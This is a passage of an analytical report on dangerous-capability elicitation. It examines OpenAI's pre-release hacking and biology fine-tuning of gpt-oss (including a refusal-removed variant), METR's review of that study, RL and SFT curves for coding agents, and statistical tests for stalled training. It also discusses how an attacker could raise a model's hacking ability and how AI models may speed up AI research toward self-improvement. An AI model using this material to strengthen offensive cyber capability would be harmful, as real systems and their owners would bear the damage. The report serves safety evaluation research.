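The small studies were also too short to reveal a late takeoff. The *unix-ctf* runs used 2,560 rollouts each and the code-breaking runs about 8,000, while the plateau that Sun and colleagues observed lasted about 346,000. If 1 in 10,000 rollouts succeeds, a run of 2,560 has a 77% chance of containing no success, and a run of 8,000 has a 45% chance. On a hacking task that hard, runs this short would almost certainly stay flat, even if the model could eventually learn the task.

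## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking before release?

OpenAI had the resources to train for much longer than the groups behind the small hacking studies. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, it used RL, SFT and other methods to see how good at hacking the model could become. RL produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and SFT produced none. OpenAI attributed this to the extensive agentic training gpt-oss had already had. The published results are consistent with that explanation, but also with the possibility that the harder exercises gave the model too little reward to learn from.

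### How OpenAI set up the test

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI was about to release. They assumed an attacker with good RL software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which is enough for a very long RL run. If an hour on an H100 processor costs $2, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, five times what Khatri and colleagues used for their longest RL run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model took 2.1 million hours, or about $4 million at that price. Wallace and colleagues don't report how long their own RL run was.

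OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges, some at high-school level, some at university level and some uncategorised. The model had a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web. To prevent cheating, OpenAI had o3, one of its earlier models, list the websites that held solutions, then blocked them.

OpenAI kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test and used the public benchmark Cybench to decide when to stop training. This early stopping guards against the kind of overfitting Normann and colleagues saw. But a rule that ends training once the score stops rising would also end a run at a temporary plateau. OpenAI doesn't describe its rule in enough detail to exclude that possibility.

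The final test also included five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. In the medium one, the agent must exploit several weaknesses in an online shop and move from one computer to another.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. If the fine-tuned model did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was below that level too.

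### Small gains on exercises, none on simulated networks

OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each CTF challenge and reported pass@12. On the professional challenges, the RL-trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. According to OpenAI, the RL-trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

These intervals are narrower than they should be. Wallace and colleagues label them 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile and so cover only 90% of the resampled scores. They also reflect only chance variation between attempts, not the choice of challenges. The test therefore can't rule out a real gain of a few points.

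The researchers also tried methods other than RL.

| Method | What OpenAI did | Effect on CTF scores |
|---|---|---|
| RL | Trained on 264 challenges | Slight rise, within the confidence intervals |
| SFT | Trained on successful attempts by a precursor of o3 | No improvement |
| SFT with rewording | Had gpt-oss put those attempts into its own words before training | No improvement |
| Choosing between commands | Had the model propose several next commands and pick the best | Minor rise |

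None of the additional methods improved the score by more than four points or brought gpt-oss level with o3.

The failure of SFT seems surprising, given that 486 demonstrations raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by about 10 points in the CTF-Dojo study. One likely reason is that OpenAI's teacher model was not skilled enough to teach gpt-oss much. It was a precursor of o3, and o3 itself scored only 3 points higher than the RL-trained gpt-oss on the professional challenges. The demonstrations also came only from the high-school and uncategorised challenges, not the university-level ones. gpt-oss gained nothing from these demonstrations, but that is little evidence of what it would have learned from a human expert's solutions to harder challenges.

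On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's two documents give conflicting results with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success when given a rough plan of the attack, while the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even then.

OpenAI ran 30 trials of each range scenario. A model that succeeded in 5% of attempts at a scenario would fail all 30 about 21% of the time. Yet RL could start learning from a 5% success rate, because more than half of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success.

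The 0% score on the ranges shows that training on CTF challenges didn't carry over to longer attacks. OpenAI didn't train the model on ranges, so the score doesn't measure how well it could learn from them. An attacker could build practice networks and train the model on them directly, perhaps rewarding it for each stage of the attack.

### How many attempts would make up for a lack of skill?

An attacker who can't improve the model can still let it try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They fitted their scores with the formula

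pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α describes how much repeated attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and this is the ordinary formula for pass@k. If α is below 1, each further attempt adds less, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The fit gives an estimate of 367 attempts.

That figure is very uncertain, because OpenAI had only 16 attempts per challenge to extrapolate from. The fitted values of p and α aren't public, but if p were 7% and α were 0.5, the model would solve 22% of challenges within 12 attempts and 75% within 367. If α were 0.4, it would solve 18% within 12 attempts but need about 1,600 to reach 75%. A difference of four percentage points within the range OpenAI measured can therefore change the estimate more than fourfold.

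The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If some are beyond it, the true number of attempts needed could be much higher, or no number might be enough.

Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker using private computers to search public source code for flaws may be able to make hundreds of attempts. On a live system, that many failed attempts would probably alert the defenders. The value of retrying therefore depends on the kind of attack, and a single pass@k score doesn't capture that difference.

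### Why biology scores rose more

OpenAI's fine-tuning looks much more successful in biology. The table shows the model's scores as Wallace and colleagues added each part of the training.

| Biology test | Released model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on biological threats | 0.0% | 62.5% | 66.9% | 71.5% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 68.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
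| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 26.5% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% |

On the first test, 62.5 of the 71.5 points came from stopping the model's refusals. That alone put it above human experts, who score about 20%. On the second test, nearly all of the gain came from browsing. The biology training itself added 0.3 to 4.6 points, about as little as the extra methods added in hacking.

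Neither of the two big contributions, removing refusals and browsing the web, helped much in hacking. There were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

The contrast between the two fields is therefore weak evidence that gpt-oss was closer to its limit in hacking than in biology. Specialised training added little in either field. In biology, OpenAI also wrote extra training data for the model's weakest skill, finding errors in lab procedures, and the model still did worse than the experts.

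### Too little skill or too little reward?

Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed at hacking mostly because of general problems. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, dropped promising approaches and sometimes gave up and guessed. Since gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent, they weren't surprised that more training on security exercises changed little.

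The SFT result gives this explanation some support. SFT doesn't depend on the model's own successes, so rare reward can't explain SFT's failure. But the demonstrations didn't cover the university-level challenges, where reward was probably rarest. So SFT may have failed because its demonstrations were too easy, while RL may have failed because the remaining challenges were too hard.

A model can also succeed often during training and still learn little. OpenAI found that gpt-oss did well on high-school challenges. If it solved a challenge 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain only successes, and a method like GRPO would get no training signal from them. At a 1% success rate, 85% of groups would contain only failures, which also give no signal. If most of the 264 challenges were either very easy or nearly impossible for gpt-oss, the average reward could have looked reasonable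 even though few groups gave any useful signal.

More training might still have fixed the failures, even though they reflected weak general skills. SFT taught one of Lbath and colleagues' models the general habit of testing its own repairs. Poor habits can also make reward rare, since an agent that mismanages its time will fail long exercises more often than short ones. The model could therefore have earned too little reward to learn general skills because it lacked them to begin with.

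Three records from the training run would help to separate the explanations.

| Record | If reward was too rare | If OpenAI's explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each challenge before RL | Near zero on most of the harder ones | Partial success on many of the harder ones |
| Length of the run | Too few rollouts to collect many successes on those challenges | Long enough for the model to learn from many successes |
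| Share of groups with any success on the harder challenges | Close to zero throughout | Substantial, with little improvement on new challenges |

The third record would be the most informative. If many groups contained both successes and failures and the score on new challenges still didn't rise, a lack of reward could not be the reason. Overfitting could be, because 264 challenges is a small set for a long run. If almost no group on the harder challenges contained a success, the run would not really have tested whether RL could teach the model to solve them.

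OpenAI has published none of the three for the hacking run. It could release them without giving attackers much help, since they describe how the training went rather than how to attack anything.

Wallace and colleagues list the small, incomplete training set as one of the study's limitations. The set covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also mention that more elaborate software around the model, such as a system that divides an attack among several agents, could have raised the model's scores.

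### What the outside reviewers examined

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace describing the study's aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do. In the model card, however, OpenAI says its hacking scores are probably lower bounds on the model's capability, because better elicitation could raise them substantially. A score can serve as both only if attackers cannot bring out more capability than OpenAI did. The case for release therefore depends heavily on how strong OpenAI's methods were.

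OpenAI asked three outside parties to review those methods before the release: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, who has studied hacking by AI agents. They saw an early draft of the paper, with details of the training data and results for a different model, o4-mini. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

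METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six concerned additional tests, one proposed a safeguard and three were requests for other information. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted. METR counts eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. METR had marked six as urgent, and it considers five of these implemented and the sixth partly addressed.

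The sixth asked for clear criteria for calling a model High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. For hacking, the model card mentions that OpenAI compares CTF scores with thresholds, but gives no numbers. This makes the flat hacking result harder to use. The fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, but outsiders can't tell whether a hidden gain of 10 points would have changed the decision or if that would have taken 50.

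In the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that would improve elicitation or testing and were relevant to catastrophic risk. They also had to be feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain. That deadline probably ruled out large projects, such as paying experts to write hundreds of new hacking demonstrations. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model, or what an actor with more resources than the assumed attacker could do.

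METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

Several of the urgent recommendations dealt with a single biology test, on which o3 had not yet outperformed the experts. None concerned how long the hacking run lasted or how often it produced a success. The review improved OpenAI's study, but it offers little support for treating the hacking score as an upper limit on the model's hacking ability.

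Besides estimating an upper limit on gpt-oss's abilities, OpenAI supported the release by arguing that other open models already scored about as well in biology. In the 2026 ICLR version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, whose weights are not public, so the argument about other open models has less support there.

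### How later results bear on the test

Most public results since then come from ordinary training or from tests of released models. They are less direct evidence of a model's limit than a developer's own attempt to find it, but some are relevant to OpenAI's explanation.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models improved steadily at security during RL after earlier agentic training, so such training can still leave room for RL to help. But few of Xiaomi's RL tasks were in security, so much of the improvement may have come from better general habits. That would fit OpenAI's view that gpt-oss lacked general skill. It would also mean an attacker could raise hacking scores with ordinary software tasks, which are much easier to collect than hacking exercises.

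Researchers have also made reward less rare on real software. *Mastermind* uses milestone rewards from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The method trains only the part of the system that plans the work, not the part that carries it out. OpenAI's 264 challenges contained nothing comparable, so its result can't show how gpt-oss would respond to such training.

Better models are also now available to use as teachers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as the strongest models released four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. Another open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched one released five months earlier. An attacker could use such a model to write demonstrations for gpt-oss, but would have more reason to use the newer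 model itself.

OpenAI's standard has also become dated. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's exercises in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws. These exercises differ from OpenAI's cyber ranges, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the zeros of 2025. The model still failed against fully hardened targets, but Irregular considers it capable enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A developer releasing an open model that strong could no longer point to a low starting score, and an error of a few points in estimating the model's limit would matter far more than it did for gpt-oss.

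## What is known about software engineering, AI research and other long autonomous tasks?

Besides hacking and biology, OpenAI's framework for severe risks covers self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement. Other groups have published training curves for related skills, mainly fixing bugs and working in a terminal. Both SFT and RL raised scores on these tasks, usually without a long plateau. But the RL curves come from attempts that last minutes, while the work that worries evaluators takes hours or days.

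### The worrying skills and their stand-ins

Evaluators use "autonomy" for a group of skills that includes self-improvement. They worry about models that could finish long software projects unsupervised, carry out AI research, or obtain money and computing power without human help.

The studies below mostly test these skills with ordinary programming, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code, which a test suite can check automatically. Two common tests are SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes as 89 tasks in areas from system administration to machine learning. These tests leave out parts of the real work. A test suite can't be used to judge whether a research question was worth asking, and none of the studies trained a model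 to acquire resources.

Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they considered gpt-oss "not close to high capability" in this area and thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise such skills much. The second reason is a prediction, since OpenAI did not measure how these skills changed with training.

### Curves from software and terminal work

Pan, Wang and colleagues (*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2024) and Yang, Lieret and colleagues (*SWE-smith*, 2025) studied imitation. They had stronger models fix bugs, kept the successful attempts and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Pi and colleagues did much the same for terminal tasks but also kept failed attempts.

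Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes using RL to train another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,500 bugs. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, also used RL to train smaller models on 3,255 automatically generated terminal tasks, such as analysing log files. Both groups used a pass/fail reward.

| Study | Method | Test | Score before and after | Training effort | Shape of the curve |
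|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | SFT | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% to 20.6% | 491 demonstrations | Still rising at the end |
| Yang and colleagues | SFT | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% to 40.2% | 5,016 demonstrations | Rising, with smaller gains later |
| Pi and colleagues, largest model | SFT | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4% to 27.4% | About 490,000 demonstrations | Rising in the two smaller models they plotted |
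| Together AI | RL | SWE-bench Verified | 23% to 42% | 200 steps, about 102,000 rollouts | Clear rise within 200 steps |
| Gandhi and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | RL | The study's own tasks | 10.7% to 53.3% | Two days on four A100 processors | Rising throughout |

As in the hacking studies, the two RL runs probably show no long plateau because the models already had some success when training began. Gandhi and colleagues also discarded every task that OpenAI's o3 failed in all 16 attempts, about half of those they generated. Even their weakest model started at 4.0% and reached 18.2%.

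### Where imitation slowed down

Yang and colleagues' model reached 28.2% with 500 demonstrations, a gain of about 21 points. Ten times as many demonstrations added only 12 more points. The larger set also came from a better teacher, so the effect of adding demonstrations alone may be even smaller. *R2E-Gym* (2025) likewise found that each additional demonstration helped less, and that smaller models could stop improving.

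Better training data can raise the score at which performance levels off. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that SFT on tasks from real software projects raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. It also compared two older training sets and found SWE-smith's artificial bugs slightly less useful than SWE-Gym's real ones, even though SWE-smith has many more. An evaluator who keeps adding artificial bugs might therefore see performance level off at a lower score than it would with real bugs.

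Performance can also level off because the model is training on the same demonstrations again. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found that its model performed best after about one and a half passes through the supervised fine-tuning data. A plateau after that point shows only that the model has exhausted the data.

Keeping only successful demonstrations can lower a model's score. Pi and colleagues' smallest model scored 12.4% after training on all their synthetic demonstrations and 5.1% after training on only the successful ones. Less than a third of the demonstrations were successful, so the smaller amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Pi and colleagues think that failed attempts also show a model realistic errors and ways to recover from them.

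Four of the Terminal-Bench tasks involve training models, which is the closest the benchmark comes to AI research. The largest model in the study scored 0% on these tasks before SFT and 50% afterwards. Four tasks are weak evidence, but in this case the model could clearly learn despite starting at zero.

### Where RL stalled

The gain from RL depended heavily on the practice tasks. Training on R2E-Gym bugs produced a gain of 19 points, but when Together AI replaced them with bugs from SWE-smith or SWE-Gym, the model improved little, and often all of its attempts at a bug failed. The researchers think R2E-Gym worked better because its bugs let the model progress from easier to harder problems.

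The researchers also tried RL on four versions of the model that had first been trained to imitate Claude, but none had improved after 100 steps. However, imitation had already brought these versions to slightly below the 40.2% that Yang and colleagues reached by running RL on the original model.

Gains on practice tasks did not always carry over to harder ones. Gandhi and colleagues' best model improved only from 1.1% to 6.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about five more tasks out of 89. Of the tasks it never solved, it got stuck repeating the same commands on 39% and ran out of turns on 26%. It had trained with at most 16 turns per attempt, while the test allowed 64.

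*SETA* (2026) got better results by applying RL to Qwen3-8B, which reached an average of 10.7% on the same benchmark. Pi and colleagues reached 13.0% by applying SFT to the same model, but the margins of error overlap, so neither method is clearly better here. *Tmax* (2026) used pass/fail RL on 13,565 terminal tasks and reports gains for models of several sizes and families.

Some groups got more information out of each attempt. *SWE-RL* (2025) rewarded a model for how closely its code change resembled the developer's. This gives credit for near misses, but it also makes the training partly imitation. Yang and colleagues list the resulting 70-billion-parameter model at 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

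In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix bugs. When it failed, they showed it the failed code and the test results and let it try again from the beginning. The model's first-attempt score rose from 27.9% to 38.9% with ordinary GRPO, and from 27.9% to 41.7% when training included these second attempts.

### How OpenAI's forecast holds up

The large gains in these studies don't refute OpenAI's forecast, because most of the models probably had much less training as agents than gpt-oss. In a closer comparison, *SETA* applied RL to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, and raised its pass@5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 54% to 58%. That is three or four more tasks, a small gain of the kind OpenAI expected.

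But gpt-oss had plenty of room to improve. Pi and colleagues list gpt-oss-120b at 18.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and their own 32-billion-parameter model scored higher after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The teacher for that model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 38.2% and came out about four months after gpt-oss. They did not train gpt-oss on the teacher's demonstrations, but anyone with its weights could. A forecast made at release can easily miss what a model could learn from later, better teachers.

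OpenAI was probably still right that gpt-oss posed little risk of self-improvement, mainly because the model started far below the level of capability that would be dangerous. A model can gain 20 points on Terminal-Bench and remain unable to do AI research by itself.

That reason gets weaker as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's contribution to research.

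Open models can do some of this work too. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an agent built on an open model with 320 billion parameters. The agent traced a series of tool-use errors to faulty training data, cleaned the data and prepared a new training run, while human experts reviewed the key decisions. A developer about to release such a model could no longer rely on it starting with little skill, and would have more reason to measure how its performance changes during training.

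*IQuest-Q1* doesn't provide that curve. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, then trained specialist versions with reinforcement learning, and finally trained one model to learn from the specialists. The results table compares the finished model with competing models, so it doesn't show how much each stage added.

### What a longer task costs

Together AI's RL run had 200 steps with 512 rollouts each, or 102,400 rollouts. At ten minutes each, these would take about 17,000 hours of agent time in total. The same amount of agent time would cover only 2,133 rollouts of an eight-hour task, enough for about four steps.

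| Initial success rate (p0) | Expected successes on the 10-minute task | Expected successes on the 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,240 | 213 |
| 1% | 1,024 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 102 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.2 |

The table uses the same success rate for both tasks, but longer tasks usually have a lower one. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and can't recover from errors would finish a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 960-step task about 0.006% of the time. If the table's two tasks had those lengths, the whole budget would most likely produce no success on the long one.

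Adding computers doesn't remove the delay before each reward. More computers can run all the rollouts of one step at the same time, but in the simplest form of RL the model can't learn from a step until its rollouts have finished. Two hundred steps would therefore take at least 33 hours with ten-minute rollouts and 67 days with eight-hour ones. Developers can start new rollouts before the old ones finish, but then the model learns partly from attempts by earlier versions of itself.

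On longer tasks, each reward also gives the agent less information about what to change. *SWE-MILE* (2026) points out that a single reward for the final code makes it hard to identify the useful steps in a failed attempt or the wasted steps in a successful one. An eight-hour attempt has many more steps than a ten-minute one but still receives only one pass-or-fail result. *IQuest-Q1* outlines a way to address this in long attempts by also rewarding segments that make measurable progress.

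At these costs, many academic groups can't afford long RL runs, but a well-funded attacker could. Together AI's run took six days on 64 H100 processors, which comes to about $18,000 at $2 per processor-hour. If its rollouts averaged ten minutes and cost grew in proportion to length, the same number of eight-hour rollouts would cost about $900,000. OpenAI assumed that an attacker might spend several million dollars.

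Imitation needs far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues collected demonstrations, their teacher models succeeded 36% of the time. At that rate, 2,133 eight-hour attempts would yield about 770 demonstrations, and 500 were enough for a large gain on SWE-bench Verified. But a teacher would probably succeed less often on longer tasks, and the strongest existing model has no better model to imitate. Human experts could write the demonstrations instead, but 500 demonstrations at eight hours each would take 4,000 hours.

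In AI research, checking a result can take more computation than producing it. The training run that the IQuest agent prepared took 939 processor-hours. If each of 102,400 rollouts needed such a run to determine its reward, the runs would take about 96 million processor-hours, or 46 times what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. RL on research tasks therefore has to rely on much smaller experiments, whose results may not hold at full scale.

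### How far current tasks outrun the published curves

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version, with more tasks than the original from March 2025.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

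The RL curves come from much shorter attempts. Gandhi and colleagues set a five-minute limit during training, and Together AI set a 20-minute limit. These limits apply to the agent's running time, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's human hours.

The tests in *IQuest-Q1* do allow a direct comparison. They gave agents six hours to reproduce known software flaws and twelve hours to reproduce research papers in code, or 36 times Together AI's limit. The model scored 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 17.9% on the harder version 3.0, where agents had ten hours. It is hard to tell from the RL curves above how far training would raise a score that low, so it would be weak support for a developer's inability argument.

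METR's time horizon estimates are imprecise for tasks this long. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the data would lower its estimates for recent models by up to 35%.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmark tasks are also much tidier than real work. It cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of task that AI could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If Naam is right, current models are further from autonomous research than their time horizons suggest. That would make a low starting score more believable, but it wouldn't show how far training could raise that score.

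Suitable tasks are scarce as well. According to Metavert, METR has only about 230 tasks, of which five take a person 16 hours or more and none takes longer than 30 hours. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that skills relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Together AI trained on about 4,500 bugs, so a developer who wanted a comparable RL curve for day-long work might first have to build thousands of long tasks, each with a reliable automatic check.

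## How can an evaluator tell a stalled run from a model at its limit?

Changing or continuing the training would improve a stalled run but not a model at its limit. Both can produce the same flat training curve, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart. Most of the tests below take far less compute than a second full RL run, but none is conclusive alone.

### What repeated attempts can rule out

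The cheapest test is to let the model attempt the task many times before any training. If the chance of success is p0, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p0)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p0 is the value at which that probability is 5%:

p0 = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Three hundred failures are therefore consistent with a success chance of up to about 1%. Even a chance that small can matter, because an RL run makes many more than 300 attempts. Sun and colleagues used 768 rollouts per step, so a run of 1,000 steps makes 768,000. The table shows how many successes such a run would contain if the model never improved.

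| Failures before training | Success chance still possible | Successes in 768,000 rollouts at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 7,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 770 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 77 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 8 |

Even if each attempt has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the run would produce about eight successes on average. An evaluator would need about 300,000 failures before the run to rule out that chance. They would need 2.3 million failures, three times the number of attempts in the run, to be confident that the run would produce less than one success on average.

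Eight successes, about 130 steps apart, may be too few for ordinary RL to build on, but the evaluator could save them and use them as demonstrations. Sun and colleagues did something similar with their HAS puzzles. They saved the model's successful programs and put up to three of them back into training whenever the same puzzle came up again. The takeoff came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than in the ordinary run.

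A pass/fail run in which every rollout fails is little more than a sampling test, because the model hardly changes. After 768,000 failures, the upper limit on p0 is about 4 in a million, but the evaluator still doesn't know how the model would respond to a few successes.

The upper limit on the success rate applies to a single task or to the average over a set of tasks. Three hundred attempts spread over 100 tasks give three per task, and if all three fail, the chance of success on that task could still be as high as 63%. The limit also holds only for the prompt and tools used in the test. Normann and colleagues' untrained model succeeded about twice as often with a detailed prompt as with a minimal one.

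What such failures predict depends on whether RL can add skills or only sharpen existing ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model as lacking a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. It also argues that RL on problems a model can solve can lead it to solve ones it previously couldn't, so a capability missing before training may appear later. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) holds that RL sharpens existing skills and extends them modestly at best.

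### Did the run contain anything to learn from?

During RL, the most useful number to record is the share of rollout groups that contain both successes and failures. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

where p is the success rate and G the group size. When successes are rare, this is about G × p. An evaluator can also work backwards. If 1% of groups of 16 contain a success, the model succeeds in about 0.06% of attempts, which is too rare to show up in most held-out tests.

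As with the gpt-oss run, a flat score is weak evidence of a limit unless many groups of attempts included both passes and failures. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video model on puzzles with a pass/fail reward. The reward gave enough signal in mazes, which the model could often solve at the start, but little in Sokoban and FlowFree, where initial success was close to zero.

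The share of mixed groups can be high even when the model learns nothing from the hard tasks. Suppose a model solves half of its training tasks about 50% of the time and never solves the other half. Nearly 50% of all groups are then mixed, but none of them comes from a hard task. Evaluators should therefore record the share separately for each task or level of difficulty. They should also measure it before any filtering like DAPO's, because afterwards it would be 100% even if the model had needed millions of rollouts to produce the mixed groups.

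A faulty checker may also produce a reward of exactly zero. When the reward is zero, *What Broke & Why* recommends first checking whether rewards vary within groups and inspecting the answer-extraction code and any format reward. Running a known correct solution through the checker takes minutes and can keep an evaluator from mistaking a software bug for a missing skill.

### Progress within an attempt

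On long tasks, the evaluator can record how far each attempt gets. In the earlier 20-step task, the first error ends the attempt. When the chance of getting each step right rises from 60% to 80%, the success rate stays close to zero, but the average number of completed steps rises from 1.5 to 4. If that average stays flat too, the evaluator can find the step where most attempts end and test it separately.

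Milestone scores can also rise without bringing the model closer to success, as partial credit did on the HAS puzzles. For example, Bradway and colleagues scored their models from 0 to 1 on each of 60 file-handling tasks, combining credit for changes to files with credit for the printed answer. With a success threshold of 0.5, the untrained model solved 48 tasks and the model trained by RL without a warm start solved 52. Neither solved any at a threshold of 0.8, because the printed answer earned no credit on any task and no attempt could reach 0.8 without it.

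Recording milestones is safer than rewarding them. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) shows that a denser reward can lower an agent's success rate, and that the distance between completing a subtask and collecting its reward strongly affects what the agent learns. If a run with milestone rewards shows no improvement, the evaluator should therefore try different milestones before concluding that the model can't learn the task.

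### Making success more common

A warm start tests whether the model can learn once it succeeds more often. If SFT raises the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, the share of groups of 16 attempts that contain a success rises from 0.16% to 15%. A sharp rise in the success rate during RL would then show that the earlier run had stalled.

If the curve stays flat, the demonstrations may be the problem. SFT on expert walkthroughs did not improve Kong and colleagues' model, although RL did. The evaluator should also test the model between the two stages, since a flat RL stage might only mean that SFT had already produced most of the improvement.

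Hints are an alternative to a warm start. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hints, used only in training, that summarise the steps of a known solution without revealing the answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly proposes that a teacher give just enough guidance to produce some successes, leaving the rest of the learning to RL.

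Xia and colleagues show that hinted attempts can also reveal something about the model's chances without a hint. They compare how probable each correct rollout y is with the hint h and without it. The average difference is the hint reliance,

ρ = average of [log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)].

They prove that ρ equals log(p_h / p) plus a term that is never negative, where p_h is the success rate with the hint and p the rate without it. It follows that

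p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ).

For example, suppose a model succeeds in 40% of hinted attempts and ρ is 7, which means a correct rollout is typically about 1,100 times as likely with the hint as without it. The model's success rate without the hint is then at least 0.036%, or about 1 in 2,700. A few dozen hinted attempts can therefore give a rough lower limit on a success rate that would take thousands of attempts to detect without the hint.

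This lower limit gets weaker as tasks get longer, because small differences in probability add up over many tokens. At ρ = 30, the guaranteed chance is less than one in 20 trillion, though the true chance could be far higher. In training, Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the length of the rollout, which helps them compare hints but means the guarantee no longer holds.

Hints that produce the most successes aren't necessarily the best for training. On one geometry problem, a short hint about the method led to success in 13% of attempts, and a longer one that set up the equations led to 38%. The longer hint gives away more of the solution, so the model may learn less that it can use alone. Xia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it without hints on six sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 21.9% after ordinary GRPO, 23.7% with hints chosen only to produce groups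 of attempts with both successes and failures, and 24.6% with hints also chosen so that the model relied little on them.

Short trials can make hints look unhelpful. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), a model trained with hints improved more slowly at first than one trained with ordinary GRPO. It sped up after about 100 steps and eventually overtook the other model, so an evaluator who stopped both runs at step 50 would have picked the method that ended up behind.

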